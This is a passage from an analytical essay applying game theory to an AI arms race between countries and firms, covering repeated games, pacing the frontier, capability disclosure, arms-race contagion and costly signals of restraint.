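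In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, and the United States has the means and motive to restrict access. A large premium also suggests a large difference between first and second place, so *k* would be high just when other countries were most dependent. The Carnegie article recommends that a country find a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut it off. It argues that such leverage is useful in almost every scenario, especially the most dangerous ones.

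Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others build leverage together through "modular sovereignty". They would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing power, while each keeps control of how it uses AI. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about security and legal control than price. Their governments would commit to buying from one another's firms. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases of all kinds, compared with up to €10 billion of public money for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories".

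The obvious objection is that the middle powers depend on the leaders more than the reverse. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy told Business Standard that access for countries such as Britain and Germany depends on the "whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Close ties to a leader offer limited protection, since the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. Chatham House likewise treats alignment with a superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay willing to share.

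Brookings accepts much of this. It estimates that its plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likeliest European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings sees as a starting point, will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will remain exposed to American decisions. Washington could also respond to a new coalition by tightening chip licences or using security ties to apply pressure.

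Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their place in the supply chain to apply pressure, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on all sides. That is prudent, but a threat these countries have ruled out will have little effect on a leader's decision to race. The middle powers also want to use their leverage to keep their access to the best models. A supplier that bargains for access leaves *k* at 1.6. Threatening to slow any racer might halve *k*, but would put the supplier's own access at risk.

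## Does repeated play make restraint stable?

In a one-round game, a country that races against a restrained rival keeps whatever it gains, because the rival never gets another turn. But governments revise their AI policies all the time and can answer a broken promise by racing too. Whether that threat keeps them to a promise depends largely on how the game ends.

### A known last round

With a disaster cost, *c*, of 1, the running example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country gets 6 if both hold back, 5 if both race, 6.6 if it races alone and 3.4 if it holds back alone. Suppose the two countries play this game ten times and both know that the tenth round is the last.

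In a ten-round game, holding back in the last round earns neither actor anything later, so both race. In round nine, both know they will race in round ten whatever they do now, so they race in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and Abraham and colleagues note that it leaves racing in every round as the only equilibrium.

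The argument fails in a Stag Hunt. If *c* is 2, the last round has two equilibria, and the countries can plan to hold back in it. Restraint in all ten rounds is then an equilibrium, although racing in all ten is one as well.

### An unknown last round

Now suppose that nobody knows which round will be the last, and each country follows a *grim trigger* strategy, holding back until it sees the other race and then racing for ever. A country that breaks the pact gains 0.6 in that round (6.6 instead of 6) and loses 1 in every later round (5 instead of 6). If the chance of another round is always δ, the average number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). A country does better by keeping the pact if this number is above 0.6, so δ must be above 0.375.

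The *folk theorem* generalises this result. If players care enough about the future, any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium. In the example, each country can guarantee itself 5 by always racing. Sufficiently patient countries could sustain full restraint, but they could also sustain a lopsided pact in which A races in every fifth round and B never does. A would average 6.12 and B 5.48, so B would still prefer the pact to a permanent race. With repeated play, governments would also have to agree on which of many possible pacts to adopt.

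Neither simple backward induction nor the standard folk theorem describes an AI race well. Backward induction starts from a known last round, and nobody knows how many rounds an AI race will have. The folk theorem assumes that the same game is played again after a breach, but a country that wins the race to AGI may end the game, leaving the loser no later round in which to punish it.

### RAND's repeated race

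Abraham and colleagues built the second version of their model around this difficulty. In every round, each country chooses whether to race. AGI fails to arrive in that round with probability *p*, and the countries then choose again. With probability 1 − *p* it does arrive, the game ends, and the countries receive the payoffs of the one-round model. (In earlier sections, *p* was the probability that a rival would hold back. Here it is only the probability that AGI does not arrive.)

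Each country also earns an interim return in every round without AGI, for instance from selling ordinary AI products. If these returns are the same whatever the countries choose, we can ignore them at first.

Repetition alone then changes nothing. If each country has to pick one policy and stick to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if *c* is larger than *k*, the acceleration gain, exactly as in a single round. The result changes when countries can respond to what has already happened. Suppose that both follow the grim trigger, and let *M* again be the average of the payoffs for coming first and second:

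1. If both keep the pact, each expects *M*.
2. If one breaks it and AGI arrives in the same round, the breaker expects *M* + *k* − *c*.
3. If AGI does not arrive in that round, both race from then on and the breaker expects only *M* − *c*.

Weighting the last two by their probabilities, breaking the pact is worth *M* − *c* + (1 − *p*)*k*. Keeping it is therefore better if

*c* > (1 − *p*)*k*

With *k* at 1.6 and *c* at 1, the pact holds once *p* exceeds 0.375. A single round of this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so repetition has added an equilibrium. The threshold is the same as in the textbook version, but there an actor that breaks the pact gains first and is punished later, whereas here it either wins before its rival can respond or loses its advantage altogether.

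The condition is easier to judge as a limit on how likely AGI can be in any one round:

| *c* | Pact holds if the chance of AGI in one round is below |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 6% |

These limits may be harder to meet than they look, because a round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond, which could be long. The model also holds *p* constant whether or not anyone races. If racing brings AGI closer, the relevant figure is the chance of AGI in the round when one country races alone. If this were 70 per cent, compared with 10 per cent while both hold back, the pact would fail with a *c* of 1.

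### What the countries earn while they wait

Interim returns can help or hurt. Let *C* be each country's return per round if both hold back, *D* its return if both race, and *F* its return if it races alone. The condition becomes

*c* + (*C* − *D*)*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)*k* + *p*(*F* − *D*)

Abraham and colleagues emphasise that when *p* is close to 1, a pact can last if *C* is larger than *D*, because the countries receive the better return for many rounds. The same formula implies that a long wait makes a pact harder to sustain if *D* is larger. Suppose that *c* is 1 and *p* is 0.9, so the countries expect nine rounds of interim returns. If racing, alone or together, earns 0.1 more per round than mutual restraint, the pact fails. The extra 0.1 is tiny next to the difference of 8 between first and second place, but it adds up to 0.9 over the nine rounds.

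It is hard to say whether *D* is larger than *C* in reality. Two countries that race might sell better products sooner, or they might spend so much on computing power that neither gains.

### Is the threat believable?

Racing is the best response to a rival that races, so neither country would want to end the punishment on its own. But a permanent race hurts both, so after a breach they might prefer to forgive and return to restraint. A government that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear the threat of a permanent race.

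A shorter punishment is less drastic. With *k* at 1.6 and *c* at 1, one round of mutual racing before returning to restraint is enough to deter a breach if *p* is above 0.6, and two rounds are enough if *p* is above 0.42. A treaty could specify such a penalty in advance, although the two sides would still have to resist the temptation to skip it.

### When the end comes into view

Abraham and colleagues list their assumption of a constant *p* as a limitation, since AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. A falling *p* can make backward induction apply again.

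Suppose both governments know that *p* will be 0.9 for twenty rounds and 0.2 from then on. In the running example with a *c* of 1, no pact can survive once *p* is 0.2, so both will race from round 21. Neither then has a reason to hold back in round 20, because the race will start in the next round whatever it does. The same reasoning applies to round 19 and every earlier round, so the pact fails in round one, even though a constant *p* of 0.9 would have been more than enough to sustain it indefinitely.

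The result is very different if nobody knows when the dangerous phase will begin. Let *h* be the chance, after each round without AGI, that the phase begins in the next round. The pact holds as long as *p*(1 − *h*) is above 0.375. If *p* is 0.9, *h* can be as high as 58 per cent. Governments could therefore keep a pact that will probably collapse within a round or two, even though they could not keep one with a fixed expiry date twenty rounds away.

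Real forecasts of AGI are much too vague to cause the complete unravelling. But the example suggests that a precise forecast could damage a pact well before the forecast date if both governments believed it. This would not happen in a Stag Hunt, where restraint can be an equilibrium even in a final round.

### How much trust does a repeated game require?

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when repeated play adds a cooperative one. A country whose rival will race in every round should also race in every round, whatever *p* is. Abraham and colleagues say this is true of all their games.

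However, repetition lowers the confidence a government needs in its rival before restraint is the better choice. Suppose the government thinks its rival is either following the grim trigger or certain to race in every round. Adopting the grim trigger is better than racing from the start if the probability of a cooperative rival is above (1 − *p*)*k*/*c*, compared with *k*/*c* in a single round.

| *c* | Trust threshold, one round | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
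|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 80% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 10 | 16% | 8% | 1.6% |

The threshold falls because a mistake does less harm. A government that wrongly trusts its rival falls behind for one round, sees what has happened and starts racing. It suffers from the delay only if AGI arrives in that round. With a *c* of 2 and a *p* of 0.9, a government would try restraint even if it thought the odds were ten to one against its rival doing the same.

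### When a lead lasts

Root, by contrast, finds that repeated play makes competition between the United States and China worse. In Root's one-round game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's dominant choice is to sabotage the other. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring also worsen the competition. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

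The two RAND publications differ in their payoffs and in the actions open to each country, but much of their disagreement could come from different assumptions about whether an early lead lasts. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a head start disappears as soon as the rival starts racing, because the two countries then have equal chances of coming first. Root allows for breakthroughs and pre-emptive strikes, which suggests that an early lead can be permanent.

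The running example shows what difference this makes. Let *f* be the fraction of the breaker's advantage that survives after its rival responds. The pact now holds only if

*c* > (1 − *p*)*k* + *pfk*

If *f* is 0, this is the earlier condition. If *f* is 1, the lead never shrinks and the condition becomes *c* > *k*, the same as in a single round, so repetition does not help.

The lead could also grow, perhaps because the country ahead uses its AI to speed up research. Suppose a lone racer has a 70 per cent chance of coming first if AGI arrives in the round of the breach. If AGI arrives later, its chance is 80 per cent, even though its rival has joined the race. Then *f* is 1.5 and, with *p* at 0.9, a pact now requires a *c* above 2.32. If *c* is 2, mutual restraint is an equilibrium of the one-round game, but this pact fails in the repeated game. Repetition has made things worse, as in Root's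 model.

This result can reverse again if risk accumulates. Abraham and colleagues subtract the loss from disaster once, when AGI arrives, so a long race is no more dangerous than a short one. If each round of racing instead lowered each country's payoff by 0.24, a race that lasted ten rounds on average would lower it by 2.4, and the pact would hold. Whether the prospect of future rounds encourages restraint therefore depends on whether the shared danger grows faster than the leader's advantage.

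### A laggard with little to lose

The grim trigger also depends on each country having something to lose if the pact collapses, and a country that expects to lose the competition anyway may not. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when such a country would gamble on a technology it does not yet know how to use safely.

Two states gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment can win the competition, cause a disaster for both or achieve nothing, in which case the game continues. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy the technology without risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is the same enmity as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

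A simplified calculation shows the laggard's reasoning. Suppose an attempt has a 14 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A laggard that would otherwise be certain to lose should gamble if *e* is above 0.44. If it had an even chance of winning safely by waiting, it should gamble only if *e* were above 0.88. A better chance of winning later therefore makes the laggard more careful, even without a treaty or threat.

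In the full model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of a gap between the two states depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. A laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. But a highly hostile laggard that is close enough to have a real chance of winning will cut corners while it is behind. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. The leader may also take more risks to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

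Safety research can also raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits for a safer version, and above 20 per cent there is one in which both wait. Reducing the risk from 18 to 16 per cent would therefore make each deployment safer, but the overall chance of disaster would rise because there would be more deployments.

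Stafford and colleagues let states respond only to current knowledge levels, so no state can punish a past breach, which is the main way repetition supports cooperation. But they report the safest equilibrium when there are several, so the dangers they find are those of the best case. Their results suggest that a hostile rival is most dangerous when it is close behind the leader. Other countries could in theory reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but Stafford and colleagues warn against reading this as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

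### Backward induction in favour of stopping

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which two firms can stop without an enforceable agreement.

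Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Developing the technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped, and each firm immediately sees if the other stops.

Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's own profits by 5 per cent and lowers its rival's by 3 per cent. The annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of development. If the firms could decide together, they would stop after two years, when the risk equals each firm's 2 per cent net gain from a year of joint progress. But if only one firm stopped then, the other would keep going, because its 5 per cent annual gain would still exceed the risk. The firm that had stopped could not restart to punish it.

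After five years the risk reaches 5 per cent, and even a firm with no active rival would stop. Its rival knows this and can safely stop first. Working backwards from the last active firm's choice therefore leads both to stop at five years. The same method ruled out cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because the last choice there was to race, whereas here it is to stop. The total risk of disaster is still about 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent under a joint decision.

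### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published a second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In this model, firms can slow down, pause and restart whenever they like.

Safety advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed, which sets a moving *safety threshold*. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Beyond it, there is a constant or growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. *Racing* means always developing at top speed. *Pacing* means that the firms advance together along the threshold. If one of them is behind, it develops at top speed to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

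One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is easier to follow with time measured in years and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. A year of top-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 6.7 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 3.3 per cent. Safety advances at half the top speed. Profits therefore grow by about 3.3 per cent a year if both firms race and about 1.7 per cent if both pace. The table shows how much each path is worth to a firm, in years of its current profit, when both firms start level at the threshold.

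| Annual risk of disaster beyond the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.0 | 13.0 | Racing only |
| 3% | 12.0 | 10.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 4% | 12.0 | 9.4 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the three regions are at 1.7 and 3.3 per cent. Below 1.7 per cent, the firms are in a Deadlock, since both prefer a mutual race. Between the two, they are in something like a Stag Hunt. There is no Prisoner's Dilemma at any level of risk, because each firm can respond to the other immediately, which makes pacing an equilibrium whenever both prefer it to a mutual race. Abraham and colleagues' condition implies the same result, because (1 − *p*)*k* shrinks towards zero as rounds get shorter. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain.

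In the middle region, slowing down first is a gamble. Suppose the risk is 3 per cent and the leader, which has just reached the threshold, is three years of top-speed work ahead. If it slows to the pace of safety, its rival catches up after six years. Slowing down is worth 11.1 years of the leader's current profit if the rival then slows down too, but 10.2 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race again. Racing from the start is worth 10.3. The leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 17 per cent.

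Whether a pause is stable also depends on when it starts. If the firms are level but have already passed the threshold, pausing means accepting some risk while safety catches up. With a constant risk of 3 per cent a year, they will pause only if the wait is shorter than about 3.7 years; otherwise, each prefers to keep racing. A government or company that waits for clearer evidence of danger before supporting a pause may find that the pause is no longer an equilibrium.

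Faster safety research, higher risk and greater patience all favour pacing. But if risk grows in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, then at some levels of danger racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close the speed of safety research comes to the firms' top speed.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model count a disaster only as lost profit, whereas a government would presumably also care about its citizens, which would favour restraint. In the model, profits also change gradually with each side's progress and nobody can win for good, so a firm that falls behind can always catch up if its rival waits. A government that expected the first country with AGI to gain lasting dominance would be closer to Root's model, and this difference would not favour restraint.

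Racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk is above 3.3 per cent. A leader then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the years of safety are worth more than the lead it gives up. This cannot happen in Abraham and colleagues' model, where one side holding back alone protects nobody. It can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down is safer until its rival catches up. Repeated play can therefore add an equilibrium in which both sides hold back, but the equilibrium in which both race disappears only if the danger is high and one side can reduce it alone.

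## What if each side is unsure of the other's capability or intentions?

In most of the models so far, each side knows how capable its rival is and how badly the rival wants to avoid a disaster, but governments rarely know either of these things. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recall in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that the United States rushed to build an atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. More knowledge would have slowed that race, but it can also speed up a race.

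### Should rivals know each other's capability?

Armstrong and colleagues modelled an AI race in which teams can gain ground by skimping on safety. In their model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

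Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak. But a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too, which is unlikely. Teams that know everyone's capability take risks if the top two are close, which happens more often. Publishing capabilities can therefore increase the danger, depending on enmity and on μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. With two teams, according to the formulas, publication is more dangerous than secrecy once μ passes 1 at the maximum enmity of 1, about 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5, and about 4.1 at an enmity of 0.1.

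The more capable team always wins in that model if both take the same precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety, as before, but a state that leads by *L* in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 0, the winner is random. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1, a tenth of what a state gains by dropping all precautions, gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning.

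The model has three settings. In the *unknown* setting, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the *private* setting, each knows only its own, and in the *public* setting, each knows both. Moving from private to public information has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to win.

The second effect is easy to calculate for two states that know they are equal. If one cuts its safety, *s*, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, where *e* is enmity, so this raises its expected payoff by *m*ε*es*/4. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where that state wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. The table compares these equal states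 with a pair in which one has a capability lead of 0.7, using the same payoffs and an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Disaster risk, states known to be equal | Disaster risk, one known to be 0.7 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 29% |
| 10 | 78% | 37% |

A close race is harmless when luck matters most and very dangerous when a small lead settles the result, so disclosure tends to help at low decisiveness and hurt at high decisiveness. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the public setting is safer until *m* reaches about 6. Secrecy is safer above that point, but its advantage would disappear if the better performer were certain to win, because Armstrong and colleagues' formulas would then put the risk at 49 per cent in both settings.

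The unknown setting is never more dangerous than the private one, but governments cannot choose it, because a state can hardly stop knowing its own strength. In all three settings, the race is more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state then keeps less of the benefit of its own precautions. If both states' precautions count equally, states in the unknown setting can cut their safety by as much as 45 per cent when enmity is 0.9.

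Roussel and colleagues, citing Armstrong and colleagues, suggest that doubt about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier. When the model includes luck, that holds only for some races. Roussel and colleagues use the same formula for the chance of winning, with *m* equal to 1/σ. Their charts use σ values of 0.1 and 0.2, which correspond to *m* values of 10 and 5. In the example above, those *m* values fall on opposite sides of the point where disclosure starts to hurt.

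### What the missile race and Sputnik suggest

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of this build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, intensified competition because it revealed a close race in space that President Eisenhower had not been treating as urgent.

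The example given of a gap that everyone can see is the one between states with and without nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most states without the weapons know how far behind they are and do not try to catch up. But the visible gap may not be the main reason, because those states also receive civilian nuclear technology under the treaty and risk retaliation if they break it. The cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they do not establish how often it operates.

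It is also hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the Americans could forecast when they would finish the bomb. On this view, sharing information about AI capabilities is safest early on.

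In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, hidden progress also makes it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace together, an effect that a one-round model leaves out. Publishing capabilities may therefore make a one-off race more dangerous but still help sustain an agreement to slow down.

### How doubt about intentions spreads

A government may know exactly what its rival can build and still not know how much the rival fears a disaster. In the running example, racing gains a country *k* = 1.6 and brings on the shared disaster cost, *c*, if the other country would have held back. Now suppose *c* differs between governments. Each knows its own *c*, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 4.

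If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, racing is better when *c* is below 1.6/*p*. A government whose *c* is below 1.6 races even if it is sure of its rival, and 20 per cent of governments are in that position. Everyone knows this, so *p* is at most 80 per cent, and the cut-off rises to 1.6/0.8 = 2. But a third of governments have a *c* below 2, so *p* is lower still:

| Governments race if *c* is below | Share that race |
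|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% |
| 2.0 | 33% |
| 2.4 | 47% |
| 3.0 | 67% |
| 4.8 | 100% |

The only equilibrium is for every government to race. Yet in 64 per cent of pairings, both governments have a *c* above 1.6, so they are in a Stag Hunt and would hold back if each knew the other's *c* and trusted the other government to hold back too. If both were known to have the average *c* of 2.5, restraint would be an equilibrium with a trust threshold of 64 per cent.

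The spiral can stop before every government races. If *c* is spread evenly from 1 to 9, only 7.5 per cent of governments race regardless. The cut-off rises from 1.6 and stops at about 1.77, where about 10 per cent race and both governments hold back in roughly 82 per cent of pairings. Universal racing is still an equilibrium too. If governments came to believe that the chance of a rival racing was above 78 per cent, the same reasoning would lead them all to race.

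In the safest equilibrium, a third of governments race when the upper limit is 5.2, but all of them race when it is 5.1. A small shift in what governments believe about each other could therefore end a restraint that had looked fairly solid.

### Baliga and Sjöström's contagion

In the example, a fifth of governments were determined to race from the start. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove that a far smaller share can be enough. Their model has the same payoffs as their later work on provocateurs. Arming has a cost, *t*, that only the country itself knows. A country gains *g* if only it arms and loses *l* if only its rival arms.

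If *g* is tiny, almost no country wants to arm against an unarmed rival. But the few that do make their near neighbours nervous. A country that is almost as keen to arm will do so to guard against them, which worries countries slightly less keen, and so on. The contagion reaches everyone if

*F*(*t*) × *l* ≥ *t* for every possible *t*

where *F*(*t*) is the probability that a country's cost is *t* or lower. Baliga and Sjöström call this the *multiplier condition*. It means that a country which expects everyone keener than itself to arm will always want to arm as well. Costs spread evenly between zero and any number below *l* satisfy it.

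Suppose that *l* is 6, *g* is 0.01 and *t* is spread evenly from 0 to 5. Only one country in 500 would arm against a rival it knew was unarmed. But after 25 rounds of the reasoning above, every country arms.

The contagion stops if countries with low costs are rare enough, or if each government already has a good idea of the other's cost. In the running example, if *c* is spread evenly between 1.59 and 3, fewer than 1 per cent of governments would race regardless of what the other side does, but all of them end up racing because so many have costs just above the level at which they would do so. If the upper limit is 9 instead, almost none race.

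It is unclear how far to trust a result that takes 25 steps of reasoning about the other side's reasoning, because real officials would probably stop after two or three. After three steps in this example, only about 1 per cent of countries would arm. The example with *c* between 1 and 4 is more worrying, because three steps raise the share of racers from 20 to 67 per cent.

### Can talk stop the contagion?

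Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can help prevent arming, even though any government can easily promise restraint and every government wants its rival to hold back. But talk would not help if tough governments simply called themselves hawks and mild ones called themselves doves, because everyone would still arm.

The code that works is stranger. Very tough governments, which will arm whatever happens, call themselves doves, hoping to find their rival unarmed. Normal governments, which have the highest costs of arming, also call themselves doves. Only those in between, the fairly tough, call themselves hawks. What follows depends on the messages:

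- **Two hawks.** Neither arms. Both have shown that they are fairly tough, so neither is the kind that always arms.
- **A hawk and a dove.** Both arm.
- **Two doves.** Normal governments hold back and very tough ones arm.

A fairly tough government accepts more arms races to learn what its rival will do, because it cares most about matching the rival's choice. When these governments identify themselves, fear of the very tough no longer spreads through them to normal governments. A normal government that hears a dovish message faces either another normal government or a very tough one. If very tough governments are rare, the risk of not arming is worth taking.

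With the numbers above, 89 per cent of governments are normal, 8 per cent very tough and 2 per cent fairly tough. If the two sides can talk, neither arms in 80 per cent of cases, one arms alone in 15 per cent and both arm in about 5 per cent. If they cannot talk, at least one side always arms. With talks, the chance of an arms race shrinks towards zero as *g* does.

This proves only that talk can work. Both governments have to read the messages in the same way, and they may ignore them, as they may ignore a provocateur's. Normal governments are also sometimes deceived by a government that only pretends to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 and later broke it.

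### Proving restraint with costly signals

A government that cannot persuade its rival with words can try a signal that costs something. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure an adversary that fears for its survival. They are concerned with preventive war, in which the adversary attacks before American AI becomes too powerful to resist. Their model has three stages:

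1. State A, the future leader, learns whether it is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive A would use a decisive AI advantage to threaten state B's survival. Only A knows its type. It then chooses a signal.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. War costs each side *w*.
3. If B does not attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth *G* to an aggressive A and nothing extra to a restrained one, and it costs B a larger amount, *V*.

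Without a useful signal, B attacks if the chance of being exploited is above *w*/*V*, where *w* is its loss from war and *V* is its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 20 and 100, for instance, B attacks when the chance is above 20 per cent.

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost:

- *Tying hands* means accepting a penalty that A pays only if it breaks its promise, such as damage to its reputation.
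- *Sunk costs* are ones that A pays at once, whatever it does later.
- *Instalment costs* come later, again whatever A does.
- *Reducible costs* are ones that A pays at once and recovers by keeping its promise. A could place AI chips in another country, for example, which would seize them if A broke its word.

Sunk and instalment costs never persuade B in this model. An aggressive A has more to gain from avoiding war than a restrained one, because it expects to dominate B afterwards, so it would send any signal of these kinds that a restrained A would send. The other two kinds work if the penalty is at least *G*. Both types of A then send the signal and keep the promise, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces, though it still can't tell. In a special case, where an aggressive A would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused, a large enough penalty can make the two types behave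 differently, which reveals the aggressive A and leads B to attack.

But *G* is so large that a country on the verge of dominating the world might not care about losing its reputation or a few billion dollars of chips. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI models' specifications and giving Congress more say over the use of force. They also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, but consider these speculative.

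A restrained government may also be replaced by an aggressive one. Patell and Guest calculate that B will refrain from attacking only if the chance of this happening in A is no more than *w*/*V*. With the numbers above, a 5 per cent chance each year would keep the total risk within that limit for four years but not five. The calculation assumes that an aggressive successor would exploit its advantage. But even that successor would keep the promise if the penalty exceeded *G*, so a change of government mainly weakens signals that rely on the character of today's leaders or on a penalty that is too small.

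Sunk costs look more useful in the running example, where the fear is of a race rather than domination. Suppose China will race unless it is convinced that the United States will hold back. An American government that secretly intends to race gains 1.6 by deceiving China. A government that sincerely wants restraint, and puts the disaster cost at 4, gains 4 by turning a mutual race into mutual restraint. Only the sincere government would therefore gain by sending a signal that costs between 1.6 and 4, such as a long delay to a major project. Sunk costs fail in Patell and Guest's model because there, unlike in a Stag Hunt, the deceiver has the most to gain.

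### When doubt helps

Patell and Guest find that reassurance is easier if B is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible at all. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that A would exploit such an advantage. With the same costs of war and domination, B attacks if it is certain that A will get the advantage. If B thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance of that, the risk of exploitation falls to 15 per cent and B does not attack.

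Roussel and colleagues likewise find that uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier. When two countries are level, doubling this uncertainty (σ) from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the chance that a country that races will beat a rival that pauses from 82 to 68 per cent. If one country is 0.2 ahead in a winner-takes-all race, the same change means that the country behind will match a pause when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 1.6, rather than 3.6.

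But σ measures luck in their formulas, and doubt about whether AGI is feasible works differently. If there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone can build AGI, the expected values of *k* and *c* both halve, and the trust threshold, *k*/*c*, stays the same. Such doubt matters if racing imposes a loss on a country whether or not AGI is possible. Suppose this loss is 0.3 and *c* is 1, which would otherwise give a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if the chance that AGI is feasible is below 50 per cent, and restraint is dominant if it is below about 19 per cent. Few people in leading AI companies would now put the chance that low.

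The best-known model of uncertainty between rivals concerns their intentions. If two players know how many rounds their Prisoner's Dilemma will last, backward induction implies that they should race in every round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) changes only one assumption, so that player B thinks there is a small chance, δ, that player A can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means holding back in the first round and then copying B's previous move.

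That small doubt benefits even an entirely selfish A. B has a reason to hold back as long as A does, but if A ever races after B has held back, B knows that A is not a tit-for-tat player, and both race for the rest of the game. With many rounds left, B's future restraint is worth more to A than a single round's advantage, so A imitates tit-for-tat. The number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

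The limit can be large. When *c* is 1, the running example fits their model exactly, and with a δ of 10 per cent, a selfish A is guaranteed to imitate tit-for-tat only while more than 98 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are loose, and cooperation can last longer than they guarantee. In a three-round game, a δ of 62 per cent is enough for an equilibrium in which both sides hold back in the first round. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

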